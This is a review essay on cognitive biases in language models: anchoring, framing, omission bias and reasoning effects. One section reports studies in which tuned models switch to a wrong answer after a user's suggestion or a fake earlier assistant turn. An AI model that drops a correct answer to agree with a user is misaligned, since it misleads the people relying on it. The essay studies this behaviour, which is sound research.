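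Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The chatbot had strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Centaur is the more informative comparison because it had also been through later training, yet acquired neither bias.

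This supports the view that later training creates biases, but it does not fit the idea that judges simply pass on their own biases. People hardly have a yes–no bias, so a model cannot have picked it up by copying their decisions. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. One judge might like a cautious "no" as an answer to "Should I leave the meeting to help my roommate?", and another might like the same answer to "Should I stay in the meeting?" Each would see only one wording, so neither would notice the contradiction. This mechanism is plausible, but the comparison involves only one model family and cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF.

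Lee and colleagues criticise the small number of moral dilemmas and offer 218 paired scenarios instead. The eight tuned models they tested advised inaction in both versions of between 6% and 55% of the scenarios. However, they had selected scenarios on which model personas representing five moral philosophies disagreed. The average was about 30% on these and about 17% on a random sample of all their scenarios. Inaction is also always the "no" answer in their pairs, so a model that tends to answer "no" would appear to have omission bias. The smaller study, by Cheung and colleagues, is better on this point because its reworded questions can distinguish this tendency from omission bias.

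### Seven misleading cues

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared the base and tuned versions of five models. They gave them multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The seven cues were:

- a suggestion from the user, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer"
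- an irrelevant but plausible-sounding argument for the wrong answer
- a true but irrelevant fact that pointed towards it
- worked examples with wrong answers
- worked examples in which questions ending in the word "squares" went with a particular answer
- worked examples that followed a pattern of hindsight bias
- a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had already given the wrong answer.

A model flipped if it answered correctly without the cue but chose the cued wrong answer with it. It resisted the cue if it answered correctly both times. The table shows flips as a percentage of flips and resisted cues combined.

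| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (46.9%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (31.7%) |
| Mistral 7B | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (49.8%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (64.7%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 of 10,248 (54.4%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (23.6%) |

Gupta and colleagues compare the raw counts of flipped answers. By that measure, four of the five base models flipped only 0.2% to 4% as often as their tuned versions. This exaggerates the difference, because the base models gave far fewer correct answers that a cue could overturn. By the percentages in the table, the same four models flipped about 1% to 13% as often, which is still a very large difference.

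Part of it may come from the format. When the prompt contained a misleading argument, most of the base models rarely gave a usable letter. Also, a model that gave the same letter to every question would sometimes be right by luck, and it would never flip. For the hindsight cue, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo each had exactly 81 correct answers and no flips. Four different models are unlikely to have reached the same number by reasoning about the questions.

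Qwen is the exception. Its base model flipped more often than the other base models, and later training more than halved the rate. Qwen's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have learned habits from those models during pretraining. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but could not test it.

They also tested OLMo 2 after each stage of its training. The base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it could answer without a cue. After instruction tuning it flipped on 57.7%, and the later stages, which include training on preferences, changed this rate much less. This is only one model family, but the result considerably weakens the argument about judges, because most of the susceptibility appeared before the developers used any preference data.

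### Finding the bias inside the model

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Gupta and colleagues recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. For each cue and each set of questions, they averaged the activations from prompts where the model flipped and from prompts where it resisted, then computed

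d = (μ_flip − μ_resist) / ‖μ_flip − μ_resist‖

The two μ's are the averages, and dividing by the length of the difference makes d one unit long. In activation space, d points from resisting the cue to following it.

A direction computed this way could merely reflect quirks of the questions. To check, the researchers computed it from all but one of the question sets and used it to sort prompts from the remaining set. In a random pair of one flipped and one resisted prompt, the flipped prompt lies further along the direction 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the tuned model, compared with 50% by chance.

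They then subtracted a multiple of d from the tuned models' activations as the models ran. They chose the multiple for each model so that at least 90% of the answers that had been right despite the cue stayed right. The share of flipped questions on which this recovered the correct answer ranged from 7% in Llama to 20% in Qwen. Subtracting a random direction recovered under 5%. The direction d therefore helps cause the errors, but at least four-fifths of them remained after it was subtracted.

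Most base models flipped too rarely to provide a direction of their own. So Gupta and colleagues gave them the same prompts and compared their activations on prompts where the tuned version had flipped with those on prompts where it had not. Some of the difference could come from how hard the questions were, so they repeated the test without the cues. For the user's suggestion, the base models' activations separated the two groups 70% of the time with the cue and 54% without it, which suggests that pretraining had already left some sensitivity to it. For the other cues they tested this way, including the cue improved the separation by almost nothing.

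These tests cover only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that answer with a single letter and no reasoning. In a pilot where models wrote out their reasoning, the direction was much weaker and mostly unrelated to the one found without reasoning. The result may therefore not apply to current reasoning models.

### Weighing pretraining against later training

The cross-tuning experiment points to pretraining as the source of the biases and the work on misleading cues points to later training, but they measured different things. Itzhak and colleagues compared the bias profiles of twelve instruction-tuned models. If instruction tuning had raised every score by 0.3, the distances between the profiles would have stayed the same and the clustering could not have detected the rise. Gupta and colleagues measured how often models followed a cue before and after tuning. Their comparison would show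 such a rise, but it cannot explain why two tuned models differ from each other. It is quite possible that later training makes assistants more biased in general, while pretraining largely determines which biases are strongest in a particular assistant.

The behaviours also differ, since most of the 32 biases in the cross-tuning experiment concern judgments and choices, while several of the seven cues concern what the user or the assistant has already said. A model might learn framing effects from its pretraining text and learn during instruction tuning to take a user's suggestion seriously.

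Itzhak and colleagues combine the two views with their idea of a latent bias, which comes from pretraining but shows only after later training. They assume this in their experimental setup, partly because base models score low, so those low scores cannot also count as a test of the idea. The idea could become impossible to refute, since any bias that appears after tuning could be called "latent". Supporting it requires independent evidence of the bias in the base model, or evidence that the bias depends on the base model regardless of how it is tuned.

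Some biases meet this standard. Base Mistral showed the certainty effect after exposure to the format, and the framing effect in the cross-tuned models depended on the base model and very little on the instruction data. The base models' response to a user's suggestion is weaker evidence of the same kind. Other biases don't. Loss aversion varied with the instruction data, most of the misleading cues had almost no effect on the base models, and Llama acquired its yes–no bias from chatbot training but not from training on human choices.

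*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traced the internal connections through which an anchor influences a model's answer. Within one model, high and low anchors acted through much the same pathways. These pathways transferred less well between the base and instruction-tuned versions, so later training seems to change how an anchor affects the answer, even if the model was already sensitive to anchors.

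None of this shows that models copy human biases at either stage. Kraishan tested five biases besides anchoring, and four of them ran opposite to the human direction in all seven of his models. The evidence for a reversal was firm for framing. If judges had passed on their own framing effect through the reward, the models should show the effect in the same direction as the judges.

The latent-bias account is therefore right about some biases and probably wrong about others. There is good evidence that later training strengthens many biases, even after allowing for base models that could not follow the questions. The evidence that it does so by rewarding the judges' own mistakes is much weaker, since large increases appeared in models that had only had instruction tuning.

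To settle the matter, researchers would have to run the costly pretraining experiment that Itzhak and colleagues rejected, and also vary the later training. They would pretrain one copy of a model on ordinary text and another on text without the suspected pattern, such as estimates that stay too close to an earlier number. They would then tune each copy on two sets of instructions, one with biased answers and one with unbiased answers, and test every version after teaching it the answer format. If the bias is latent, only the copy pretrained on ordinary text will become biased after tuning on the unbiased instructions. If later training creates the bias, both copies will become biased after tuning on the biased instructions, and neither will after tuning on the unbiased ones.

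Researchers could answer part of the question much more cheaply by training a public base model such as OLMo 2 only to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions, with no advice, opinions or human preferences in the data. This might not take much training, since Itzhak and colleagues cite earlier work in which 1,000 good examples were enough to bring out strong abilities in a base model. If the framing effect then appeared, it would have to come from pretraining, because nothing in the arithmetic could have taught it. If it appeared only after ordinary instruction tuning, the instruction data would be the more likely source.

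## The view that many reported biases are not human biases, or not errors

Both of these views assume that the tests reveal human-like errors of judgment. Critics argue that some of the answers are reasonable, that others are mistakes people don't make, and that a question may have been in the model's training data.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the first of these arguments in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. Some psychologists and philosophers defend people against charges of bias by arguing that the researchers misread the task or applied the wrong standard. Thorstad thinks these defences work at least as well for models. He counts something as a cognitive bias in a model if it would be one in a person, and he thinks a bias must violate a genuine standard of good reasoning, so an answer that departs from logic is not a bias if logic was the wrong standard. He applies this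 argument to three published charges of bias in models.

### Choosing cards

The first charge concerns Wason's selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. In one version, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the rule is that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Only an ace without a two on the other side breaks the rule, so the logical choice is to turn over the ace and the seven. Fewer than 10% of people do this, and most turn over the ace and the two. Models also make many mistakes on the task, and like people they tend to do better when the rule is realistic.

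Thorstad's rival explanation comes from the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater. They suggest that people are trying to find out whether every ace has a two behind it or aces and twos are unrelated. The best card to turn is the one expected to most reduce uncertainty between these two hypotheses.

For example, suppose 10% of cards have an ace on one side, 20% have a two on the other, and the hypotheses start out equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Turning the ace removes 0.61 bits on average, the two 0.15, the seven 0.05 and the king 0.01. The seven is a poor choice because cards without a two are common and few of them have an ace under either hypothesis. The ace and the two, the usual "wrong" choice, are therefore the most informative pair as long as aces and twos are fairly rare.

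This explanation fits people better than models. In the later version of their study, Lampinen and colleagues made everyone choose exactly two cards. The models chose the equivalent of the ace and the two less often than people did, and more often chose a pair that included the equivalent of the king, the least informative card. The exact errors depended partly on how the researchers scored the answers, so this evidence is not decisive.

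Thorstad also argues that models can reason logically when the task calls for it. In an early version of the same study, a few rounds of practice moved the answers of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, substantially towards the logical choice. But in the later version, worked examples improved accuracy only mildly, helping more on easier tasks, and content still affected the answers. Thorstad's defence also does not excuse a wrong answer when someone asks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, even if it is usually more sensible to ask whether the conclusion is likely to be true.

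### Missing drug interactions

The second charge comes from Lin and Ng's *Mind the Biases* (2023). They trained a model to read a sentence about two drugs and choose one of five labels: four kinds of interaction, or none. In their dataset, 85.2% of the pairs had no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms in 100 sentences with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model would choose each label 20% of the time. Their model chose "no interaction" 72% of the time. They compared this to availability bias because the model favoured the answer it had seen most often. Thorstad calls the model GPT-3, but it was BERT-base, which is much smaller.

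Thorstad replies that anyone who knows that 85% of pairs don't interact, and nothing about this particular pair, should guess that it doesn't interact. Availability misleads people when the examples that come to mind are unrepresentative, but the model drew on all its training data. The 20% standard is also arbitrary, because merging the four kinds of interaction into one label would raise it to 50%.

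These are good objections to the 20% standard, but it is less clear that the model had learned the true rate. After training on 100 examples, it chose "no interaction" about 98% of the time, and after 1,000 examples, only about 60%. A model tracking the true rate would not change so much. Some of the change could come from the words left in the sentences, since 80 of the 100 originally described real interactions.

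Even a reasonable estimate can lead to a bad answer. Lin and Ng found that when the model misclassified a real interaction, it most often labelled it as no interaction. If missing an interaction is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a tool should warn whenever the probability of an interaction exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A model that reports only the most likely label would give no warning when the probability is 30%. Thorstad's defence may show that the model is not irrational, but a pharmacist would still have reason to object to the missing warning.

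### Anchoring in code

The third charge comes from Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*. They gave programming problems to two early code-writing models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. They placed an "anchor" function before each problem, which began like the correct solution but continued with wrong lines, such as a loop that printed each input. The anchors lowered both models' accuracy. When the prompt included at least one line of the correct solution, Codex copied the start of the loop into 32% to 61% of its answers.

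Thorstad mainly objects that these anchors were informative, since they resembled correct solutions and often contained the beginning of one. He compares them to the asking price of a house, which affects what buyers will pay but is also evidence of the house's value. To establish an anchoring bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have to show that the models relied on the anchors more than was justified, which they did not try to do. Thorstad adds that it would be reasonable for the models to treat even an irrelevant anchor as relevant, because the programmers who wrote their training data were rarely trying to mislead anyone.

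Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain away. Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated function before each problem, ending in a line such as the one programmers use to mark a function as unfinished. Codex solved 32.9% of the problems without the extra function but only 2.4% when the function ended in that line, which it copied into 91.7% of its answers. Each problem still included a description of the task and examples of correct results, so the drop is strong evidence that Codex gave the function too much weight. Copying the line may be a good way to predict the rest of a file full of unfinished functions, but it doesn't help someone who needs a working one.

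### What Thorstad concedes

Thorstad accepts that some biases are real and harmful, and that people should try to reduce them. He calls this position "anti-Panglossian meliorism" in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Thorstad, 2024), a summary of an earlier version of his paper. Dr Pangloss is the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that this is the best of all possible worlds.

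His example is the framing effect. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, asked three chatbots to choose between programmes to fight a disease that would kill 600 people. All three switched programmes when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths, though Google's Bard was consistent when they retested it that August. Thorstad considers this good evidence of a framing effect and thinks the effect is undesirable. In the newer version of his paper, he doesn't analyse a framing case, but says researchers must still assess the remaining charges of bias one by one.

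The concession is reasonable, but the disease problem is among the best known in psychology, so the chatbots could have learned the usual human answers from their training text.

### Similar answers, different causes

Thorstad also argues from the resemblance between models and people. He says it would be surprising if such different systems made the same mistakes, but less surprising if rational pressures led both towards the same good solution. The argument would be more convincing if the models had developed independently of people, but they learned from human writing, so they could have copied the mistakes from it.

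A model's resemblance to people is also not good evidence that it copied them. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) tested a version of GPT-3 for five effects known from human psychology. Most of the human experiments measured reaction times, so the researchers instead measured the probability GPT-3 gave to the correct answer, and spaced out the letters of some words to make the tasks harder. GPT-3 showed four of the effects. For example, people respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. GPT-3 gave the correct answer a higher probability when its instructions paired small numbers with the word "left" and large ones with "right", at least when the size of the number mattered to the task. Psychologists have attributed the human effect to reading direction or to the asymmetry of the brain, neither of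 which applies to GPT-3. Shaki and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 had imitated such effects or developed them independently.

GPT-3 did not show the fifth effect, anchoring. It had to estimate the length of strings of 40 to 60 random symbols after seeing either small numbers (10 to 29) or large ones (71 to 90). In the simplest version, its average estimates were 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. In two other versions, where the anchors were the lengths of other strings, large anchors led to lower estimates than small ones. Shaki and colleagues also could not replicate the anchoring that Jones and Steinhardt reported in GPT-3.

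This result is now mainly of historical interest, since later studies have found anchoring in many models. The task was also unusual because the anchor was given to GPT-3 as a line of computer code, without the question Tversky and Kahneman asked their subjects about whether the answer was above or below it. A number in a question about a budget could affect a model's answer even if a number in code does not.

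Some mistakes don't resemble human ones. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) tested seven models on twelve classic tasks, ten times each. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) report in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* that many of the wrong answers came from arithmetic errors or from correct reasoning followed by the wrong conclusion.

Models also favour certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that every model tested favoured the first option. Among the other options, the models chose B more often than D. The effect was smaller in larger and instruction-tuned models. *Machine Psychology* (2023) notes that models can also favour words that are common in their training data, but the two effects are easy to confuse. Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task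 Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, found that some effects that earlier studies had attributed to common words were due to position.

A constant preference for the first option cancels out when researchers subtract the control answer from the treatment answer. It doesn't cancel out if a more confusing treatment prompt makes the preference stronger. For example, a model might choose the first option whenever it is unsure, and that option might be to allocate 0% of the equipment. If adding an anchor makes the model unsure more often, its average answer will fall whatever the anchor's value. The result would look like a bias against the anchor, even if the number itself had no effect. Researchers can check for this by reversing the order of the options.

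### Familiar questions

Many studies have used published psychology problems without changing the wording, so the models may have been reproducing text they had already seen. *Machine Psychology* calls this a significant shortcoming of the field. Rewording the problems may not be enough. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), a study of a popular exam benchmark, concludes that paraphrasing deals with word-for-word memorization, but detecting more diffuse memorization requires new material.

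Avena and colleagues made the most direct comparison of classic and disguised problems. They tested eight recent models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with and without written-out reasoning. The models were nearly perfect on famous probability puzzles, apart from Simpson's paradox. When the researchers put the same mathematics in a new story, the models' performance fell by more than 20% on average. The models without written-out reasoning did worst.

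Another of their puzzles shows how memory can cause an error. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant hoping to win a car chooses one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the new version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the contestant wants one of the sheep, a valuable one that the host cannot tell from the other. The host opens a door at random from the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep. If the contestant has chosen the valuable sheep, the host is certain to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant has chosen the car, the host does so only half the time. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely as the remaining door to hide the valuable sheep, and the contestant should keep it. Several models switched, which is the right answer only to the original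 problem.

Memorization can therefore make a model seem more or less biased than it is. The model may repeat the well-known mistake, as GPT-3 may have done on the Linda problem, or the well-known correct answer. Avena and colleagues report that recent models no longer make the old errors on classic tests.

The comparison could understate the effect of memory, because some of the stronger models recognised the disguised puzzles, or overstate it, because a new story may be harder to follow. Probability puzzles also provide little evidence about anchoring or framing.

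But models still show biases on new questions, so memory of famous problems cannot explain all of the results. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes how Suri and colleagues replaced the Linda problem with one about a woman reading in a café. GPT-3.5 was worse than people at seeing that she is more likely to be an artist than an artist who likes to read. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on 220 scenarios prepared with psychologists and found answers consistent with human biases, including anchoring.

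### When a detail is truly irrelevant

One reply to most of these objections is that if an irrelevant detail changes a model's answer, the answer is unreliable, whatever the cause. A manager whose equipment budget depends on a random number has the same problem whether the model copied human anchoring, misread the question or tends to choose certain options.

The reply fails when the detail is informative. A detail d is irrelevant to an answer a if

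P(a | x, d) = P(a | x)

where x is everything else the model has to go on. In words, learning the detail should not change the probability that the answer is right. A number meets this condition if the prompt says that it came from a random generator, but a number in a client's brief usually doesn't.

A user's suggestion can also be informative, so whether it is an error to follow it depends on how reliable users are. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance of being right, B 20%, and C and D 10% each, and the user then suggests B. If users are right 70% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, B is now 64% likely and the model should switch to it. If users are right only 40% of the time, A is still the best answer, at 50% against 33% for B.

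Tests of sycophancy often hide this, because the suggestion is always wrong and the model cannot know that. Avena and colleagues added wrong suggestions to their probability problems. A wrong answer alone reduced accuracy by 11% on average, and one with a fallacious argument by 7%. When the argument was another model's mistaken solution, accuracy fell by 34%. The resulting wrong answers are errors by the standard of mathematics, since each problem contained everything needed to solve it. But a model that is unsure of its own working has some reason to take a plausible argument seriously.

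In medicine, the person asking often knows things that the model doesn't. In RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* (2026), Dr Dietrich, a radiology resident, warns that a radiologist may unintentionally build an assumption into a question. The assumption could be a hunch, or it could come from examining the patient. A model that always ignored such assumptions would sometimes discard the best evidence available. To show that they bias a model, researchers need to know how often the assumptions are right and whether the model follows them more than that justifies.

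## How large the biases are, and whether more capable models have less

If these biases are just mistakes that weak models make, building better models will remove them. Early evidence suggested this was the case. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) prepared 150 new problems in the style of the cognitive reflection test, whose problems tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera seems to cost 40 cents but actually costs 20. The researchers gave the problems to several hundred people and to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

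| | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5% of the time, but only because most of their answers made no sense. This human-like error became more common as models learned to follow the question, then disappeared within two generations.

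Written reasoning accounts for part of the improvement. When the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra, its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but it made other mistakes instead, and only 28% of its answers were correct. GPT-4, however, still got 88% right when told to answer without any reasoning, possibly because it had seen many similar problems in training. Two solved examples raised davinci-003's accuracy on one type of problem from 2% to 92%. Familiarity with similar problems is a less likely explanation for the improvement on a more varied set of trick questions, such as where whales have their gills. Davinci-003 spotted the false assumption 18% of the time and GPT-4 88% of the time.

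All these questions have a right answer that a model can check. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answered questions about beliefs more rationally but questions about preferences less rationally. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judgments of probability, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave two rational answers and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro gave ten. On six questions about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical irrational human answer once and the later Claude 3 Opus gave it four times. One of these questions offers a choice between a sure $500 and an even chance of $1,000, then presents the same final outcomes as losses from a larger starting sum. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes the larger models' preferences more human. Six well-known questions are weak evidence for a trend, and all these models are now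 old, but later work also finds this difference between the two kinds of question.

### Two broad measurements

Malberg and colleagues' benchmark covers 30 biases in 200 management scenarios, with five tests per bias in each scenario. Across the twenty models they tested, the average score was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring, but close to zero for several other biases. The average for status quo bias was −0.42, so the models preferred change where people tend to prefer things as they are.

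They found no clear link between the strength of a model's biases and either its size or its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4o scored 0.60 for anchoring, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.35. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.46, the 70-billion version 0.64 and the 405-billion version 0.40. However, their overall measure of strength ignores the direction of each shift, so it is very noisy and could hide a modest improvement.

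*The Bias is in the Details* did find less bias in larger models. Its researchers turned their scenarios into 27,500 prompts and collected over 2.8 million answers from the 45 models. The share of answers that fitted the bias being tested ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this share fell steadily to 31% at 32 billion parameters and was no lower at 72 billion. Representativeness bias, the habit of judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype, did not decrease with size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model showed it in 57% of its answers and the largest in 60%.

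The researchers also wrote each prompt at five levels of detail. The average share of biased answers was 39% at the lowest level and 34.5% at the highest. Availability bias fell from 28% to 13%, but overattribution, which means explaining behaviour by someone's character when the situation could explain it, rose from 33% to 46%. Some of the more detailed prompts also asked for objective and accurate answers, so the extra information may not account for all of the improvement.

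The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke biases, so 17.8% and 57.3% are weak evidence of how often a model errs in ordinary use. They also labelled answers as biased whether or not the answers were correct, so the figures are not error rates even for these scenarios. In one example, a player can take 100 coins or accept a gamble worth 150 on average. Taking the 100 counts as biased, though a cautious player could reasonably do that.

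Guessing also affects the figures, because the test has no control prompt. On a question with three options, one of them biased, a model that chose at random would look biased a third of the time, but an answer unrelated to the question counts as resistance to bias. A tiny model's score of 57.3% could reflect bias, guessing and failure to understand, and so could some of the improvement with size.

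### The case that reasoning helps

Psychologists often blame biases on fast, intuitive judgment that slower thought can correct. If the same is true of models, reasoning models should be less biased than others. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested this by having models haggle over 161 products from online listings. In one condition they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They measured how well the buyer did with

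u = (p_max − p) / (p_max − p_target)

Here p is the agreed price, p_target is what the buyer hopes to pay and p_max is the most the buyer should accept. The buyer scores 1 for paying the target price and 0 for paying the maximum. The table shows how much the buyer's score fell when the seller opened with a high price.

| Buyer | Not warned about the tactic | Warned about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
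| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ and Qwen2.5 make the cleaner comparison because QwQ's developers built it from Qwen2.5. For an apartment that the seller hoped to let for $2,550 and the buyer hoped to rent for $1,530, a fall of 0.41 is worth about $290 and a fall of 0.26 about $190. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only after it was warned.

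Haggling isn't a clean test of anchoring, though, because an opening price is informative, like the asking price in Thorstad's example. A seller who starts higher and concedes at the usual pace will end up with a higher price, even if the opening offer doesn't affect the buyer's judgment. The reasoning models got better prices than the others even when the seller wasn't told to open high, so they may just be tougher negotiators.

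*The Bias is in the Details* offers some support from a different kind of test. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave fewer biased answers than Qwen2.5-32B for all eight biases, including framing, where 18% of its answers were biased compared with 40%. The paper nevertheless concludes that reasoning clearly reduces only framing bias, and results from other pairs of models support this. DeepSeek's reasoning version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave fewer biased answers than the original for framing (30% compared with 59%) but more for confirmation bias (22% compared with 8%).

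### Kraishan's test of longer reasoning

Kraishan tested whether bias falls as reasoning gets longer. He used thirty items, five for each of six biases, and made 12,350 calls to the models. He compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning, and compared DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 with their non-reasoning counterparts.

The reasoning models were slightly more biased in all four families. On average, their bias scores were larger in magnitude by 0.031 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157). Reasoning is therefore unlikely to reduce bias by a large amount on average across these thirty items.

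Kraishan also limited how many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) the models could use for reasoning, with limits as high as 8,192. The models mostly did not respond to these limits as he intended. Claude never averaged more than 620 tokens, GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 under every limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. He therefore compared each model's bias with the number of tokens it actually produced, and found that bias did not reliably fall in any model as that number rose.

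This shows how these models behave when a manager asks them an ordinary question about a budget and they are allowed to think for longer than they do. It is weak evidence about long deliberation, since 117 tokens is less than a hundred words, and no item drew more than about 3,400 tokens on average from any model.

The overall average also has a problem with loss aversion, which had by far the largest average score of the six biases (−0.586) and contributes roughly a third of the total. Kraishan points out that always choosing the option with the highest expected value would produce this result. If reasoning made a model do that more consistently, his measure would count the model as more biased, even though many economists would call it more rational.

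### What five items can show

Asking seven models the same question ten times shows precisely how they answer that question, but not how they would answer others. Kraishan therefore treated each bias as having only five independent observations, one per question. Anchoring was reliably in the human direction (p = .037 after correction for multiple tests) and framing was reliably in the opposite direction (p = .010). With so few observations, the reversals of confirmation bias, loss aversion and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing course of action) were not statistically reliable.

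The same limit affects his most practical result. When he added an instruction to the anchoring prompts to restate every number before answering, anchoring fell on all five items (p = .057). Even if the instruction did nothing, all five items would move in the same direction one time in sixteen, so a simple count of directions could never give a p-value below .0625. The result is about as consistent as five items allow. However, the average score fell by only 0.015 from 0.163, which leaves more than nine-tenths of the anchoring in place. On the question about testing equipment, a fall of that size would move the allocation by one and a half percentage points.

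Malberg and colleagues found positive averages for all six biases that Kraishan took from their benchmark. The two studies use different units, so only the signs in this table can be compared.

| Bias | Malberg and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.16 |
| Framing | +0.41 | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| Availability | +0.11 | −0.04 |
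| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 | −0.07 |

Kraishan suggests three possible reasons: he averaged ten answers per prompt, used only five items per bias and tested newer models. Averaging reduces noise but should not reverse a sign. He doubts the choice of items is responsible, because the signs agreed across all seven models. But all seven answered the same items, so anything unusual about those items would affect every model. The studies may also have handled items with reversed answer scales differently. Running an older model such as GPT-4o on Kraishan's thirty items would help distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does, the reversed framing effect is less certain than its p-value alone would indicate.

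### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that anchoring depends on what a model already knows and how confident it is. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B anchors for real and invented quantities. The anchors had no effect on its estimates of the real quantities but almost completely determined its estimates of the invented ones. Bose notes that this could be rational, because the model had no other information about the invented quantities. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and followed them when they were unsure, whether or not they were right.

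More capable models know more facts, so they will look less anchored on factual questions even if they treat anchors the same way older models did. Anchoring may persist in Kraishan's study because models cannot recall how much equipment a fictional company should allocate.

Reasoning should also help more when a problem contains a way to check the answer. A model that guesses 40 cents for the camera can add up the prices, get $1.80 and try again. A model that allocates 56% of the equipment after reading the number 74 has nothing to check its answer against, since it never sees the question without the number. Longer reasoning may then only produce a longer justification. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) gives an example from two general reasoning tests. When Qwen3-8B's answer midway through its reasoning differed from its final answer, the researchers asked it to choose between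 them. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time, and on one of the tests it never chose the earlier answer when that was correct. A warning supplies the missing check, which would explain why o1 resisted the seller's high opening price only after learning about the tactic.

Measured bias also depends on how the test is worded. Gpt-oss-120B showed a framing effect only when Bose's prompt named the experiment, so it may have been reproducing the known result from its training data. Bose also cites Pagliaro's study of eleven biases in eight models, in which prompt wording contributed more uncertainty than chance variation did for most of the biases.

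### The newest models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested models from the second half of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its anchoring test used factual questions, with anchors that the prompt described as random. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. The score was

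AI = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

A model whose estimates are unaffected by the anchors scores 0, and one that repeats the anchors scores 1. If the true value is 100 and the model's estimates are 102 and 98, the score is about 0.05. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average scores, while the much smaller and older Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini could already answer so many of the questions correctly that the researchers dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for those models.

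The newest models did well on other biases too. They combined base rates with test results almost perfectly when the prompt gave the numbers. People who learn an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, but these models shifted slightly the other way when asked to set the outcome aside. Labelling an option as the status quo had no confirmed effect when the models were told that the label was random. Advice from an informed adviser still moved their answers by more than five percentage points, so they were not ignoring everything they read.

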